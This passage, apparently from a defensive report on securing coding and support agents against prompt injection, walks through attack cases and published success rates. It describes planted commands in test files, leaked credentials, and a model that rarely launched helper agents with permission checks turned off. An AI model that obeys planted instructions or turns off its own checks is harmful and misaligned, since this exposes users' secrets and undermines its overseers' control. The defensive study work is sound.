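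Kolluri and colleagues report a loss in completed tasks of up to 30% for FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo. This figure is presumably an average over the whole benchmark, because the table shows a larger loss on banking tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* adds that tracking labels through variables, or by running the model several times, slows an agent considerably.

The test closest to a coding agent's work used a simulated GitLab site with attacks planted in issues. Kolluri and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with Prudentia, an agent they built on FIDES that takes the policies into account when it plans. The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of 48 cases, depending on the model, and never diverted Prudentia. But the tasks only required posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent could do without reading the attacker's text.

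### Limits that hold no matter who wrote the text

Other measures limit the consequences when an agent does obey the wrong person, and they work even if every label is missing or wrong.

A company can check whether each agent's credential is limited to one repository. The agent in GitLost could not have fetched the private README with a token for only the public repository. But a billing agent with such a token can't trace a fault into a shared library that another team maintains, so an engineer has to start a second job in the library's repository. The limit also leaves the agent's own repository exposed.

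**A company can check whether outsiders' text can start any job that holds secrets.** Guan's attacks on three commercial agents exposed credentials that the agents could reach while they ran. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of how Agentic Workflows is built, describes a way to keep most credentials out of reach. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the machine. A separate proxy holds the language model key and forwards the agent's requests, and a gateway holds the GitHub token. The agent can therefore use both services without holding either credential, so it cannot print them.

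This arrangement can break the agent. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that many coding agents expect full access to the machine and fail in a simple container. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent run the machine's own compilers and other programs but hides selected folders. Tests that need a password for a live service will still fail. The arrangement also doesn't protect secrets that someone has saved in the code itself, as in Zenity Labs' first test on Cursor.

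A company can check where an agent is allowed to write. In Cato's demonstration, the model showed internal data to the customer. An agent allowed to write only internal notes could not have done that, but a support employee would then have to send every reply.

GitHub's version holds everything the agent tries to post until the agent has finished. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. A second AI agent, which has no write permission, then checks the held output for leaked secrets and malicious code and can block all of it. Limits on the kind and number of outputs protect less when a leak looks like ordinary work. For example, GitLost needed only one comment, which its workflow allowed.

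A company can check whether the agent has **limited network access**. Even with auto-run on, a firewall that allows connections only to approved addresses would have stopped Cursor from sending out the cloud credentials in Zenity Labs' second test. It would not have blocked a comment on the Jira ticket, because an agent that works on Jira tickets needs access to Jira.

The company has to maintain the list of addresses, and the agent can't read documentation on a site that nobody has approved. GitHub also removes links to unapproved sites from issues and comments before the agent reads them. If a customer's report links to a screenshot on such a site, the agent won't see the link.

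A company can check whether it uses separate agents to read tickets and change code. The first needs no access to code, and the second doesn't need to see the customer's words. The link between them is the weak point, because a free-text summary from the first agent can carry a planted instruction to the second. Limiting the first agent to a fixed list of answers is safer. If the workflow that labelled issues for OpenAI's Codex project had accepted only the names of existing labels, a stranger could have made it apply the wrong label but couldn't have run a command.

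For the payroll company, a fixed list might show that the ticket concerns payslips and is urgent, but it would leave out the detail the second agent needs, which is that the date is wrong only for people paid on the last day of the month. The company could let more detail through, but the separation would then protect it less.

**Human approval.** *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* notes that coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run commands, delete files or open files outside the project. If these requests had been turned on, a developer would have had a chance to stop Zenity Labs' attacks on Cursor, but people who get many approval requests start approving them without reading.

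Labels can reduce how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents running OpenAI's o3-mini needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 in total, while FIDES, which asked only when an action broke the policy, needed about 19. FIDES completed 50.1% of all tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for the first agent and 59.1% for Prudentia.

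Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a text instead of an action. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten things to do, and a person can read and endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. An engineer at the payroll company could likewise read the customer's ticket and endorse it before the agent starts. This is safe only if the engineer sees the same text as the agent, including anything the web page hides, and the endorsement lapses if someone edits the ticket.

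### How far can a company rely on the model?

Recent models appear to resist most attacks, based on published figures. In an update on 3 August 2026, OpenAI reported success rates for attacks that came through emails, web pages, code repositories and other outside material. According to TechRepublic, the average was 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. When another OpenAI model attacked Sol directly through chat, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded.

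For coding alone, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts per scenario. The card dates from June, and Anthropic has since published newer ones. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, concludes that resistance to indirect injection improved again. The November card also covers prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

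A low success rate is less reassuring when a support desk accepts unlimited tickets. If the 0.41% rate applies to each attempt independently, someone who sent 200 tickets would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

Rates also depend on the test. Luna had the lowest of OpenAI's three figures for indirect attacks, but it was the only model that complied with any of the real attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay. The replay was small, and OpenAI's figures average over several kinds of source. A company that uses Luna to sort tickets can't tell from either result how well the model will resist attacks in the company's own tickets.

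According to the commentary on the September card, a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is also that it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify. Anyone who writes a ticket can make such a claim. In fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the model also launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. A company should therefore enforce its limits in software that the agent can't change.

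How an employee uses the agent matters too. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted a command in 20 real open-source projects that would send a file from the machine to an outside server. They put the command in a build file for one of the four tasks and in a test file for the other three. They then ran Codex with GPT-5.4, without human approval, in 1,920 combinations of project, task, wording, added instructions and attack design.

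| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The agent read the planted file in most runs of both the first and second tasks, but it was much more likely to execute the file without comment when it was told to run tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent treats a build file as something to inspect and a test file as something to execute.

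The wording of the request mattered less. The researchers collected real requests from social media, grouped them by style and rewrote each task in three of the styles. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with a plain request, 21.1% with a vague, chatty one, 20.5% with a very short one and 26.5% with one full of typing errors. After controlling for the task and the added instructions, they found that only the very short requests had a success rate that differed from that of the plain ones by more than chance would explain.

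The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this: a short request makes the agent explore more and discover the planted file, or it makes the agent do less work and never reach the file. The results support the second. In one project, the agent used its tools 37 times after a short request, stopping before it got to the tests that contained the command, and 52 times after a plain one. Agents given short requests also completed fewer tasks (54.7% against 62.3%), so writing shorter requests is a poor security measure.

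Telling the agent to be careful didn't help much either. The agent gave warnings in 14.8% of runs with extra productivity instructions and explicit security rules, compared with 10.5% of runs with no added instructions. But the attack succeeded about equally often, in 22.3% and 22.6% of runs, in many cases because the warning came after the command had run.

The choice of coding tool made a larger difference. When the agents were asked to run tests without added instructions, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of runs with Codex and 13.1% with OpenCode, an open-source agent, although both used GPT-5.4. With Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 12.2%. A company therefore can't learn much about a particular product's resistance from the published resistance of the model behind it.

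The study measures something narrower than prompt injection, because the planted command ran as part of the build or the tests. An engineer who ran the build or the tests by hand would have triggered it too. An attack counted as successful only if the file reached the outside server. A firewall that blocked unknown addresses would therefore have reduced every success rate to zero, even though the agent would still have run the attacker's command.
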